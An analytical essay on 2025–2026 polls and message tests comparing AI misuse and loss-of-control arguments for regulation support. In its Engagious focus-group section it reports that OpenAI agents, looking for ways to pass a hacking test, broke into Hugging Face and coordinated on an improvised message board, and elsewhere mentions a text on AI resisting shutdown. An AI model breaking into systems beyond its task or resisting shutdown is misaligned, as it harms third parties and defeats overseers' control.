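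There is some direct evidence against a strong version of avoidance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those with little prior familiarity, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. The attendees chose to come, so they were not the people most inclined to avoid the subject, and there was no comparison group. Still, they heard an unpleasant message at length and didn't shut it out.

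Lack of personal reference has the same problem as fear of death as an explanation, because very few Americans have had any dealings with weapons of mass destruction either. They do know of precedents in Hiroshima, the Cold War and the anthrax letters of 2001. The oldest respondents grew up with the threat of nuclear war, which may be why they responded well to the weapons theme. But a danger that has already happened to other people is familiar without being personal, and a message could use that familiarity in a way that the paper's account doesn't cover.

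Of the three reasons, only exponential growth clearly separates the themes. To accept a warning about superintelligence, readers have to believe in much more progress than they do to accept one about a chatbot that helps a terrorist. This difference could have mattered in this test only if the existential-risk messages relied on future progress.

Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they are inferring that these theories apply to AI and have no direct experimental evidence for this. They call for controlled studies that measure people's attitudes and behavior after they see different framings.

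### The paper's limitations and its backers

Seismic Foundation and Blue State list other limitations, and the small number of messages is the most relevant to weapons and existential risk. They suggest testing more, including some with images. They also caution that Google searches are volatile and don't predict lasting mobilization, and that their wider survey covers only five countries, mostly rich democracies. They don't list the fact that MaxDiff scores are relative. They hope campaigns about everyday harms will produce rules that also guard against catastrophe, such as safety testing before release and independent audits, but they accept that such campaigns could instead end with age limits on chatbots.

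The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to raise public concern about AI, produced *From Catastrophic to Concrete* jointly with Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. In July 2025, in a press release for Seismic's *On the razor's edge*, its founder Sander Volten said that people care about AI because of its effects on their children, relationships, jobs and mental health. Three months later, Seismic helped test messages on most of these subjects against messages on extinction. Its earlier position may have affected the test, because someone who expects a theme to fail may write duller messages for it without meaning to.

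That worry applies mostly to the gap between everyday harms and existential risk. The paper's case was built on harms close to home, so it depended on messages about jobs and children beating those about extinction. It didn't depend on weapons messages doing the same, and a strong result for them would have been slightly awkward. The researchers therefore had little reason to favor either side in the comparison between weapons and extinction.

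## Quinnipiac and CBS polls: people using AI or AI acting alone

In September 2026, Quinnipiac and CBS polls asked about a distinction that the Seismic test blurred, between people using AI to do harm and AI doing harm on its own. In both polls, more respondents worried about people using AI. Neither pollster showed respondents a message first, so the answers reflect worries they already had.

In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, Quinnipiac University Poll asked American adults which of two dangers concerned them more. AI "being used by humans to do harm to humanity" concerned 52% more, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity. Only 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity, and 12% had no opinion. The poll also found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

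For CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults between September 16 and 18, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use AI to harm others. Since both were majorities of the same sample, some respondents must have held both worries, which a question that made them choose one could not have shown.

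Quinnipiac's 19-point national gap is hard to interpret, but it is unlikely to be due to sampling error. Even a poll of 300 people would have a margin of error of only about 10 points on a gap like this one.

### How a slight preference becomes a wide gap

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist and associate dean at Quinnipiac, said that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. The poll shows only that many more Americans lean that way, because a forced choice counts a slight preference the same as a strong one.

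Suppose 100 people rate both dangers out of 10. Sixty-one of them give misuse an 8 and AI acting alone a 7, and the other 39 do the reverse. The average ratings are 7.6 and 7.4, which is almost a tie. If the same people had to choose one danger, they would split 61 to 39 for misuse, as did the Quinnipiac respondents who chose one of the two.

Real ratings vary more than this, but people who worry more about one AI risk also tend to worry more about others. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 survey by Clearer Thinking, a group that makes tools for better reasoning. In the survey, 403 Americans rated 16 worries about AI, and the average correlation between any two worries was 0.48.

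With that figure it is possible to estimate how large a difference in worry lies behind Quinnipiac's result. If ratings of the two dangers follow bell curves with equal spread and a correlation of *r*, then

average difference ≈ *z* × √(2 × (1 − *r*)) standard deviations

where *z* is 0.28 for a 61–39 split. A correlation of 0.48 gives a difference of about 0.29 standard deviations, or roughly a third of a point on a typical five-point scale. If the correlation is 0.8, the difference falls to 0.18. A campaigner who saw only the 52 and the 33 would probably guess something much larger.

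In principle the forced choice could also hide a chasm, with half the country terrified of misuse and indifferent to AI agents. Quinnipiac's other answers make that unlikely. Only 33% chose agents and 14% chose neither danger, so at least 26% of the whole sample were concerned about human survival and still more concerned about humans. (Support for regulation doesn't divide along this line either: 86% backed independent safety standards, which is only possible if most people on each side of the choice did.)

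### Which humans, and what harm?

Quinnipiac's wording covers a terrorist with a virus, but also a government at war, a gang that clones voices to steal money, and a troll farm that makes deepfakes, so the 52% is not a result for bioterrorism alone.

The Clearer Thinking survey suggests the more ordinary harms explain much of it. Participants rated each worry from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). These are the worries closest to the two arguments, by average rating.

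| Rank of 16 | Worry | Who or what does the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation, including deepfakes | People using AI |
| 2 | Scams and manipulation | People using AI |
| 3 | Authoritarian control | Regimes using AI |
| 5 | Concentration of power | Whoever controls the most advanced AI |
| 6 | "Slaughterbots" (autonomous weapons) | Whoever deploys the weapons, or the weapons themselves |
| 7 | Ceding more and more control to AI | Nobody in particular |
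| 13 | Superintelligence | An AI far more capable than humans, or a person who controls it |

The top three worries all involve people using AI against other people, and their lead over the bottom twelve is too large to be due to chance. None of the top three involves mass killing. The list had no item on biological weapons, so the survey doesn't show where the standard misuse message would have ranked.

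Superintelligence, the item closest to the loss-of-control argument, did poorly, but its wording mixed loss of control with misuse. About half the participants read a longer description of each worry. The description of superintelligence began with the risk that a person who controlled such a system might control the world, then added that the system might be impossible to control. Someone who rated this worry highly could have been thinking of a human dictator rather than an uncontrollable AI.

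Some of the 52% may be worried about harm from AI executives rather than terrorists. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. When CBS News (2026) polled Americans in May, 78% thought that AI companies and developers were trying to give themselves more power. A warning about a company-led coup might address this worry, while a warning about a stolen pathogen would not, though both describe misuse.

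Quinnipiac's other option, "Autonomous AI agents," is also narrow. It is an industry term that suggests software that takes actions. A person who fears that humanity will gradually hand its decisions to machines may not recognize that fear in the phrase. Yet the fear is common. In October, 62% of respondents in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI.

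### More likely or more terrible?

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* measured likelihood and severity separately, which a question about "concern" does not do. In the October 2023 survey, voters rated how likely each scenario was within a decade or two on a slider from 0 to 100%, and rated its impact on another from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

Both voters and AI experts rated the existential scenarios as much less likely than other kinds of risk, and much more damaging. Which danger "concerns" a person more therefore depends on how they weigh likelihood and damage, and a pollster's forced choice doesn't specify how to do that. For example, a voter might give a terrorist attack a 40% chance and an impact of 60 out of 100, and an AI takeover a 10% chance and an impact of 100. If she multiplies chance by impact, the attack concerns her more,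 by 24 to 10. If she thinks only about how bad each would be, the takeover concerns her more.

The survey's scenarios differ in size as well as in who or what causes the harm, so the results don't by themselves show that people find loss of control less believable than misuse. One misuse scenario had terrorists use a biological or chemical weapon made with AI against a large number of civilians at least once in twenty years. The existential scenarios were a worldwide AI dystopia, the collapse of civilization, and extinction. A single attack is easier to believe in than the end of civilization, whoever is responsible.

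The existential scenarios also weren't all about loss of control. Only the dystopia scenario described AI overthrowing governments. The collapse scenario gave the example of losing control of an automated food supply, and the extinction question named no cause, so a voter could have been thinking of an engineered plague.

A better comparison for the terrorist attack is a scenario in which an AI system that people rely on for safety, such as a disaster warning system, malfunctions and many people die. Nobody intends the deaths, and humanity survives. The researchers classed this as an accident and describe accident risks as medium in both likelihood and impact. That fits the idea that voters doubted the existential scenarios because they were so extreme, rather than because they lacked a villain. This is only weak evidence, since a malfunctioning warning system has no goals of its own.

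After attention checks, the sample had 396 voters, and the researchers had to weight their answers heavily to match the electorate. They estimate that the weighted results are about as precise as those from an unweighted sample of 140. That is enough to separate existential risks from the rest, but not to rank scenarios with similar ratings.

Voters also saw the two kinds of danger as connected. Those who thought misuse likely tended to think geopolitical conflict likely too, and those who expected conflict tended to expect catastrophe. Experts treated these likelihoods as more independent. Some voters may see a terrorist attack as a plausible first step toward the disasters that loss-of-control messages describe, in which case asking them to choose between the two makes little sense.

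Results also differ between polls that ask about concern and polls that ask about likelihood. Quinnipiac found 73% concerned that AI could threaten human survival. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,545 adults between October 9 and 13, with a margin of error of 2 points for the full sample, and found that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. Opinion probably didn't change that much within weeks. A person can be concerned about something that "could potentially" happen without rating its risk as high.

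In the same poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, the largest share for any risk ABC News reports. This could mean a criminal using AI to break in or an AI agent breaking in by itself, which makes the comparison harder. Respondents had heard of both kinds of hacking by October.

### Party and age

According to CBS News, views on AI harm don't closely follow age or party, but other polls from the same weeks found a party gap. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll of September 18–21, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. ABC News found that 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans rated extinction a high risk.

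The party gap narrows when the question is about controlling AI. An October poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, reported in Daily Sabah's *Americans across party lines want AI kept under human control*, found that about eight in ten adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. But about three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Some Republicans may doubt that extinction is likely and still want humans in charge, so a loss-of-control message could needlessly lose their support by predicting extinction.

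The party gap may be recent. In October 2025, the Clearer Thinking survey found that neither conservatism nor progressivism predicted overall concern about AI. A survey of its size (403 people) would usually detect a correlation of about 0.14, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans in YouGov's poll is probably equivalent to a larger correlation. By October 2026, President Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax". The samples and questions differ too much to prove that concern became partisan between the two polls, but campaigners who rely on older polls to claim that AI risk is nonpartisan have reason to recheck.

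Younger people tend to be more pessimistic about AI. ABC News reports that 65% of adults under 30 think AI is bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. The AP-NORC poll also found more concern about the speed of AI development among people under 30 than among those aged 60 or over.

None of these party and age figures compares misuse with loss of control, so they can't show whether the weapons messages that did well with Trump voters and older people in the Seismic test did so because those groups fear human attackers more than rogue machines.

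### People expect AI to prevent pandemics

Public optimism about AI in biosecurity is an obstacle for campaigners whose main example of misuse is a terrorist who makes a plague with a chatbot's help. In Seismic's 2025 survey of 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, respondents expected AI to do the most good over the next five years in biosecurity and pandemic prevention. People with high incomes were especially hopeful.

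The finding is less surprising because "biosecurity and pandemic prevention" combines two subjects. Specialists associate "biosecurity" with engineered pathogens, but most other people, having lived through Covid-19, probably think of faster vaccines and better hospitals. Respondents also placed the subject near the bottom of the list of today's problems, so few of them were likely to have been thinking of bioterrorism.

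People can hold this hope and also fear an attack. Someone might expect AI to prevent ten natural outbreaks and help cause one deliberate outbreak, and consider that a net benefit.

It is hard to predict how such a person would react to a bioweapon warning. They may grant that AI could design a virus but assume that it will also design the vaccine, which would weaken the message. Or the warning may affect them more because it tells them something they hadn't considered. The misuse-like arguments in the AI Impacts survey may have benefited from that kind of novelty. Either way, a writer would do better to concede the medical benefits first and then explain why an attacker might stay ahead of the defense than to leave readers to raise the objection themselves.

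The Clearer Thinking survey included a small experiment on whether extra explanation raises concern. It randomly assigned participants to read either one sentence about each worry or that sentence plus a longer description with examples. Average concern was 0.14 points higher with the longer version on the scale from 0 to 4, a difference that was not statistically significant. Travis M. takes this as evidence that more detail does not meaningfully increase concern.

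That reading is too strong for an experiment of this size. With about 200 people in each group, it would usually detect a difference of 0.28 standard deviations. Judging by the spread of the scores, a rise of 0.14 points is about half that. A large effect is unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed one of the size campaigners normally hope for. The descriptions were also written to inform rather than to answer an objection, and none was about biological weapons.

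### Is the gap narrowing?

The polls so far don't show whether a year of news about AI agents has moved people toward fearing AI that acts alone. Quinnipiac's September release compares some answers with those in the March edition, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but gives no earlier figure for the choice between humans and agents. The share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53% in September, barely changed since March. But a person could become much more afraid of rogue agents without changing their answer to that question.

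The October polls don't allow the same comparison. AP-NORC asked about human control but had no matching question about misuse, and the ABC News question about hacking didn't separate misuse from loss of control. Comparing Quinnipiac's 19-point gap with any of these results would mostly reflect differences in question wording.

If Quinnipiac repeats its question, a change will have to be large to be visible. For two shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ in one simple random sample of *n* people, the standard error of the gap between them is

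√((*p*₁ + *p*₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²) / *n*)

If 52% of 1,000 people give one answer and 33% give another, the standard error of the 19-point gap is 2.9 points. For the change in the gap between two such polls, the standard error is about 4 points, so the polls would usually detect a change only if it was 11 points or more. If the gap fell by half, they would miss the change about a third of the time.

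A clear narrowing of the gap could mean that people had grown either more afraid of AI acting alone or less afraid of people using AI. Asking about each danger separately, as CBS did, would show which had happened, if the pollster used the same wording both times.

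## Experiments that measure support for regulation

Polls such as Quinnipiac's can't show which argument wins more support for regulation. Showing that would require a randomized message test with both arguments and a question about policy. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Several studies come close, but each lacks a different part.

In *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, describes three online experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. Participants were randomly assigned to read a short message or, in the control group, nothing, and the questions covered support for policies to prevent harm from AI. The design was suitable, but every message was about AI and bias, so the experiments didn't test the loss-of-control or misuse argument.

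Political consultants also test messages, but not always for their effect on policy views. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people online in March. In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), the technology think tank ITIF objects that Blue Rose used the last slide of a report on AI to identify the rhetoric that most "increases support for Democrats". ITIF has its own position in the debate over regulation, but if its description is correct, the outcome was support for a party, which can rise without any increase in support for new laws.

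The British trial by Social Change Lab, in which extinction was the least mobilizing harm, had an unusually good outcome measure, signatures on a real petition for AI regulation. According to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, more than a quarter of participants had signed by the end. The post gives only this total, not the share of signatures after each text, and it doesn't mention a text about misuse. Environmental harms scored 100 on the trial's index, job loss 58 and extinction 14. Since the top score is exactly 100, the index probably rates each harm relative to the highest-scoring one, in which case a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act.

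### An Oxford experiment with both dangers in every text

The most informative experiment on policy support comes from an Oxford master's dissertation, which its author, Johanna, summarized on the Effective Altruism Forum. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about AI risk. The first article was frightening and covered only the risks, the second was hopeful and highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

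All three articles explained that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe if bad actors used them or if they got out of control. Every reader saw both arguments, so the experiment compares tones rather than the two arguments. It is still useful here because it measured perceived risk and support for regulation in the same people.

The frightening article raised perceived risk most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Participants rated the risk of an existential catastrophe from 1 ("extremely low") to 7 ("extremely high"). In the control group, 2% answered 7, compared with 9% of those who read the frightening article. With about 300 people per group, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The share who answered 1 was a third as large among readers of the frightening article as in the control group.

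Johanna asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Readers of all three articles supported this more than the control group did. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant. Groups of 300 are usually large enough to detect a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations, so hope may have a small advantage over fear, or none. An automatic summary on the forum attributes greater support for regulation to the hopeful article, but the data can't establish that it raised support more than the other two did.

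Johanna attributes the hopeful article's performance at least partly to readers' beliefs that regulation would be effective and that the article was credible. Readers found the frightening article less credible. Yet people who felt more fear tended to support regulation more, whichever article they had read.

This explanation is plausible but less well supported than the experiment's main results. Participants were randomly assigned an article, but their fear and their faith in regulators were not randomly assigned. Someone who already trusted federal agencies would probably rate regulation as effective and support it after reading anything. A commenter on the forum also pointed out that, with only one article per tone, some other property of the texts might have caused the differences. Johanna herself urges caution because she tested many things without firm hypotheses and struggled to choose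 the right statistical analysis.

If faith in regulation does matter, each argument has its own difficulty. A reader of a misuse message may doubt that a law would stop a terrorist, although the law could apply to the company whose model the terrorist uses. A reader of a loss-of-control message learns that nobody knows how to control these systems, and may reasonably conclude that a federal agency doesn't know either. A campaigner could add a sentence to either message on what the regulation would do. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), for instance, describes a script that moved from everyday concerns to catastrophic risks and then to the need for regulation.

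Johanna also asked about a six-month pause on some AI development, and the frightening article had the strongest effect on support for it. Fear was associated with more support for a pause and hope with less, perhaps because hopeful readers thought existing efforts were already working. Campaigners for a new agency and campaigners for a pause may therefore need different messages, even for the same audience.

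### Wilson's pilot and the Harvard event

A much higher number comes from a pilot study by Noah Wilson, who reports that 80% of participants became more supportive of federal AI regulation after about three minutes of reading. He recruited 80 Americans through Prolific, an online study service, for $125.71, and added 20 friends and family members. Each person read one of four texts and then answered two questions about how it had affected their concern and their support for regulation.

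The study had no control group, and Wilson didn't ask for people's views before they read. The 80% is therefore the share who said a text had changed their views. Some may have said so out of politeness, or reported an opinion they already held as a new one. Such answers may be common. In the AI Impacts survey, which asked people before and after they read, only 20% raised their stated chance of catastrophe, while 79% of Wilson's participants said they had become more concerned. Differences in the texts and questions probably don't explain all of that gap.

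Wilson also treats two effect sizes as evidence that the reading had a moderate impact. Both are values of Cohen's *f*, which measures how much the average answers differ between the four texts, relative to the spread of answers within each text. If all four texts had been equally persuasive, *f* would be zero, so it cannot show how much the reading changed anyone's mind.

As a comparison of the texts, the result for regulation is about what luck would produce. With *k* groups and *N* people,

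*f* = √(*F* × (*k* − 1) / (*N* − *k*))

where *F* is the statistic from the significance test. When the texts don't differ at all, *F* still averages about 1, because small groups never come out exactly equal. For four texts and 100 people, an *F* of 1 gives an *f* of about 0.18, and Wilson found 0.176.

None of the four texts made the misuse argument. One told a story of gradual loss of control, one compared superintelligence to something more familiar, and one explained how an AI system that takes its goals literally might seek resources or resist being turned off. The fourth, on expert opinion, included "the malicious use of AI" in a list of concerns but described loss of control or extinction as the most pressing one. The story of gradual loss of control had the highest average score for increased support (2.04), and the text on literal goals had the lowest (1.60). With about 25 people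 per text, the study was likely to detect a difference between two texts only if it was at least around 0.8 standard deviations. Wilson presents the story's higher score as a lead for future research, and the study is too small to support a stronger conclusion.

The 2026 Harvard event also presented a loss-of-control case with no misuse case to compare it with. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes how Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study, so Soares helped evaluate his own talk.

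The attendee surveys didn't ask about regulation. The closest question was whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Of the 89 matched attendees, 93% agreed before the event and 96% agreed afterward. Strong agreement rose more, from 73% to 85%. Someone who agreed could still prefer more research to new laws.

When AI Impacts printed counterarguments under its arguments, most people who changed their answer lowered it. At the Harvard event, the average estimate rose even though Kestin put objections to the speaker, Soares. Two likely reasons are that Soares could reply and that the attendees had chosen to come.

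### From perceived risk to policy support

Campaigners often assume that the more frightening argument will also win more support for regulation. The strongest evidence for this is a correlation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, by Justin Bullock and colleagues, uses a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. People who saw AI as more dangerous were much more likely to support slowing its development (a correlation of 0.60) and banning some advanced forms of it (0.64).

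Both figures are high for opinion research, and the link held after the researchers controlled for age, gender, income, politics, exposure to AI, and trust in governments, companies and AI itself. With these controls, a one standard deviation increase in perceived risk was associated with 0.49 standard deviations more support for a slowdown and 0.59 more for bans.

The correlation doesn't show that frightening people would make them want regulation, for three reasons.

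Some people may support regulation before they believe that AI is dangerous. Someone who dislikes big technology companies may want to restrain them on principle, and then find it easy to believe that their products are dangerous. A message that changed this person's estimate of the danger would not change their reason for supporting regulation.

A third trait may also produce both opinions. Distrust of AI technology could explain part of the link, since people who trusted AI less saw more risk (a correlation of −0.43) and wanted a slowdown more (−0.46). But if trust were the only thing connecting the two opinions, they would correlate at about 0.20 (0.43 × 0.46), a third of the actual correlation. A broader pessimism that the survey didn't measure could account for more.

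Part of the link may come from some people's tendency to agree with whatever they read, since respondents answered every question about risk and policy by rating their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7. The survey allows a rough check because it included both "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and the same sentence with "oppose". A perfectly consistent person's two answers would add up to 8. The averages, 4.90 and 3.40, add up to 8.30, so the tendency was present but mild.

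Even if the 0.49 link between perceived risk and support for a slowdown were entirely causal, a message's effect on support through perceived risk would be only about half as large as its effect on perceived risk. Suppose a misuse message raises perceived risk by 0.1 standard deviations more than a loss-of-control message does. The difference in support would then be about 0.05 standard deviations. A randomized test would need about 1,570 people per group to detect the difference in perceived risk, and about 6,300 per group to detect the difference in support. A campaigner could therefore find out which message is scarier with a much smaller test than it would take to find out which one increases support for regulation more, unless the messages also affect support in some other way, for example by making regulation seem workable.

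The Oxford experiment suggests that support for regulation depends on more than perceived risk. The article that raised perceived risk most was not the one that raised support for a federal agency most. However, the difference was too small to be sure of with only 300 people in each group.

The 2023 survey also provides little evidence for choosing between the two arguments. It measured perceived risk with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that "robots/AIs" may be harmful to the respondent, to people in the United States, and to future generations. None mentioned people who use AI to do harm. Fear of terrorists with AI might be more or less strongly correlated with support for regulation than fear of AI itself.

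*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which respondents chose between proposals for regulation. The proposals differed in features including whether the rules aimed at safety or innovation, whether government or industry was in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People who rated AI as a high risk preferred safety rules by a wider margin than people who rated it as a low risk. The two groups differed much less on who should regulate and at what level. The experiment did not vary how risky respondents thought AI was, so this too is a correlation. If seeing AI as a greater risk does cause the stronger preference for safety rules, a frightening message would increase support for safety as a goal more than support for any particular regulator.

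### Most people already support safety standards

Both arguments also have little room to increase support for moderate regulation, because most people already favor it. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 9% opposed it. No message could raise that support by more than 14 points. The 9% who opposed the standards are likely to have firmer views than the rest and to be harder to persuade.

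Two successful messages are therefore hard to tell apart. Suppose one persuades a quarter of the people who don't yet support a policy and the other persuades a fifth. This is how large the gap would be for three policies with different levels of support in recent polls, and how many people a test would need to detect it.

| Starting support | After the stronger message | After the weaker message | Gap | People needed in each group |
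|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% (independent standards) | 89.5% | 88.8% | 0.7 points | about 31,000 |
| 63% (a temporary ban instead of no regulation) | 72.3% | 70.4% | 1.9 points | about 9,400 |
| 30% (stop until someone can evaluate safety) | 47.5% | 44.0% | 3.5 points | about 3,200 |

The stronger message has the same advantage over the weaker one in every row, but that advantage is about ten times harder to detect when measuring support for standards than when measuring support for a halt. The assumptions are also generous, since few short texts persuade a fifth of the people who don't already agree.

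A message has less room to raise support on a yes-or-no question than on a question about strength of feeling. In Quinnipiac's poll, 91% of respondents thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, but 17 points of that came from people who called it only "somewhat" important. A message could move them to "very important" without raising the 91% total, much as strong agreement rose at Harvard among people who nearly all agreed beforehand. That may help a campaigner more than a few extra supporters would, because lukewarm supporters rarely write to their representatives or change their vote over an issue.

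A message might also protect existing support for regulation. Companies will tell the public that regulation would let China take the lead in AI or delay new medicines. Even if an argument doesn't raise support above 86% when people first read it, it could keep support from falling when they later hear these objections. None of these studies measured whether the loss-of-control or misuse argument does this.

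### Pauses, bans and testing rules

Persuasion has more room to raise support for policies that would stop some AI development altogether. When Quinnipiac offered respondents four options for the pace of development, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down.

The AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans on AI and publishes the results for policymakers, asked about a wider range of measures. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. They also preferred standards to a ban on systems more powerful than today's, by 66% to 21%, but they preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%.

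Support for a ban rose from 21% to 63% when the alternative changed. The AI Policy Institute interprets this as a rejection of having no rules more than a wish for prohibition, which seems right. The 42-point difference is far larger than the effect of any message in the studies so far. Support for a pause may therefore depend more on which alternative people have in mind than on which danger they have just read about. This also helps explain why polls on the subject disagree. For *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 adults. It reports that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. That is about twice the share that chose to stop when Quinnipiac also offered a slowdown.

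The choice of argument may matter more for a pause than for testing rules, and not only because support for a pause has more room to change. In the Oxford experiment, the articles' tone seemed to matter more for the pause than for the federal agency. In the 2023 survey, perceived risk predicted support for bans somewhat better than support for a slowdown. The arguments also support different remedies. Not building a system is an obvious response if nobody can control it, but a worldwide halt may look excessive if the danger is a terrorist who gets help from a chatbot. If this reasoning is right, a loss-of-control message should have its largest advantage on pauses and bans, and a misuse message should do relatively well on testing and access rules.

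Some of the AI Policy Institute's results seem to fit, with statements about loss of control drawing more support than testing proposals. Eighty-two percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, and 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure that someone addresses it. Mandatory safety testing before release had 71% support, and federal testing for national security, probably the closest of these to a misuse policy, had 59%.

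The 84% for loss of control and the 59% for misuse are not directly comparable because the questions differed. The loss-of-control items asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, a format that tends to produce agreement, while the testing items asked them to support or oppose a proposal. The item on Congress combined a claim about danger with a demand for action, and its wording, "ensure it is addressed", did not commit anyone to a specific policy. The ban covered anything more powerful than today's systems, while the 82% item covered only AI smarter than humans. Many voters may see smarter-than-human AI as a distant prospect and see no downside to forbidding it.

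The party figures are a little more informative, because they compare two groups' answers to the same question. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support national-security testing (65% to 56%), but Democrats were more likely to support congressional action against loss of control (87% to 82%). This resembles the Seismic test, in which messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters. With about 340 Republicans in the sample, the first gap is about the smallest the poll can detect, and the second could easily be due to chance. National security also covers competition with China, so Republicans who favor such testing may not be thinking of terrorists.

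Voters choosing between mandatory standards and no regulation read both arguments at once, because the description of the standards named measures to prevent people from using AI to create bioweapons and to prevent AI from evading human control. A voter who cared about only one of these dangers had good reason to choose standards, so the 78% support doesn't show which danger persuaded them. For some questions, the AI Policy Institute already gave different wordings to random parts of its sample. It could have done the same here, mentioning only bioweapons to half the sample and only the evasion of control to the other half. That would have been a small version of the missing head-to-head test. With about 500 people in each half, and allowing for the weighting, it would usually have detected a gap in support of about 10 points.

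## Engagious focus groups: does rogue AI sound like science fiction?

A common worry about the loss-of-control argument is that it sounds like science fiction. In July 2026, participants in focus groups run by the message-testing firm Engagious found warnings of an AI catastrophe implausible. In August, Engagious ran new sessions with a script that described a real incident, and the danger seemed much more credible to participants, even though it also reminded them of films.

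Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of dial tests with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The first took place on July 28 and 29, and the second on August 13 and 20. Engagious has run its dial tests online since 2020, so one group can include people from different parts of the country. The plan was to start with problems people already saw in AI, use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks, and then call for regulation.

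In the first round, the main reason given for worrying about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The agents were looking for ways to pass a hacking test and had shared discoveries on an improvised message board. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

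Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people no longer saw warnings of future dangers as fearmongering.

The second script had four parts:

1. Current problems, including jobs, data centers, privacy and harm to children.
2. Emerging problems, with the Hugging Face incident as the example.
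3. Future problems: people causing catastrophes with AI, people using AI to gain control over others, and AI threatening humans by itself.
4. Government measures to reduce these risks.

The third part combines the misuse argument, something close to the coup case, and the loss-of-control argument. Since participants heard all three, the tests can't show which was most persuasive. The Hugging Face story was about AI acting alone, but it may have made misuse more credible too, because an AI that can break into a company would be useful to a criminal. A dial test can in principle give a separate reading for each line of a script, but Engagious reports no dial scores and does not say how many people took part.

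### What else changed between July and August

Engagious credits the incident for the improvement. That is plausible, but the firm made at least four changes to the script. It added the incident, dropped the company leaders, and acknowledged that AI risk sounds like "science fiction" and "Hollywood". It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing. These four changes could be combined into 16 different scripts, and Engagious tested two of them.

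Dropping the company leaders may have helped by itself. Most Americans in Quinnipiac's September poll distrusted the leaders of AI companies. A conservative who distrusts Altman could find the same danger more believable without his endorsement.

Admitting that rogue AI sounds like science fiction may also have helped. A participant about to object that it sounded like a movie would already have heard that admission, and might have trusted the rest of the script more.

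AI users in the first round didn't think AI was making them dumber, so they heard a claim that contradicted their own experience before they reached the catastrophic risks. The new line, about dehumanization, scored much better, especially with liberals. If credibility carries over from current problems to future ones, as Engagious had planned, the better opening would have made the later warnings more believable even without the Hugging Face story.

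News coverage is a less likely explanation. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' involvement on July 21, a week before the first groups met. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company described the agents' message board at a security conference on August 5, between the two rounds. OpenAI's full report and a separate analysis by the research organizations METR and Redwood Research came out on August 26, after the last group. Most participants first heard of the incident from the script, so earlier coverage can't have changed many of their minds.

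The groups may also have differed, since participants were not randomly assigned to scripts. If each round had a hypothetical 40 people, comparing the two would usually detect a true difference only if it was at least about 0.6 standard deviations.

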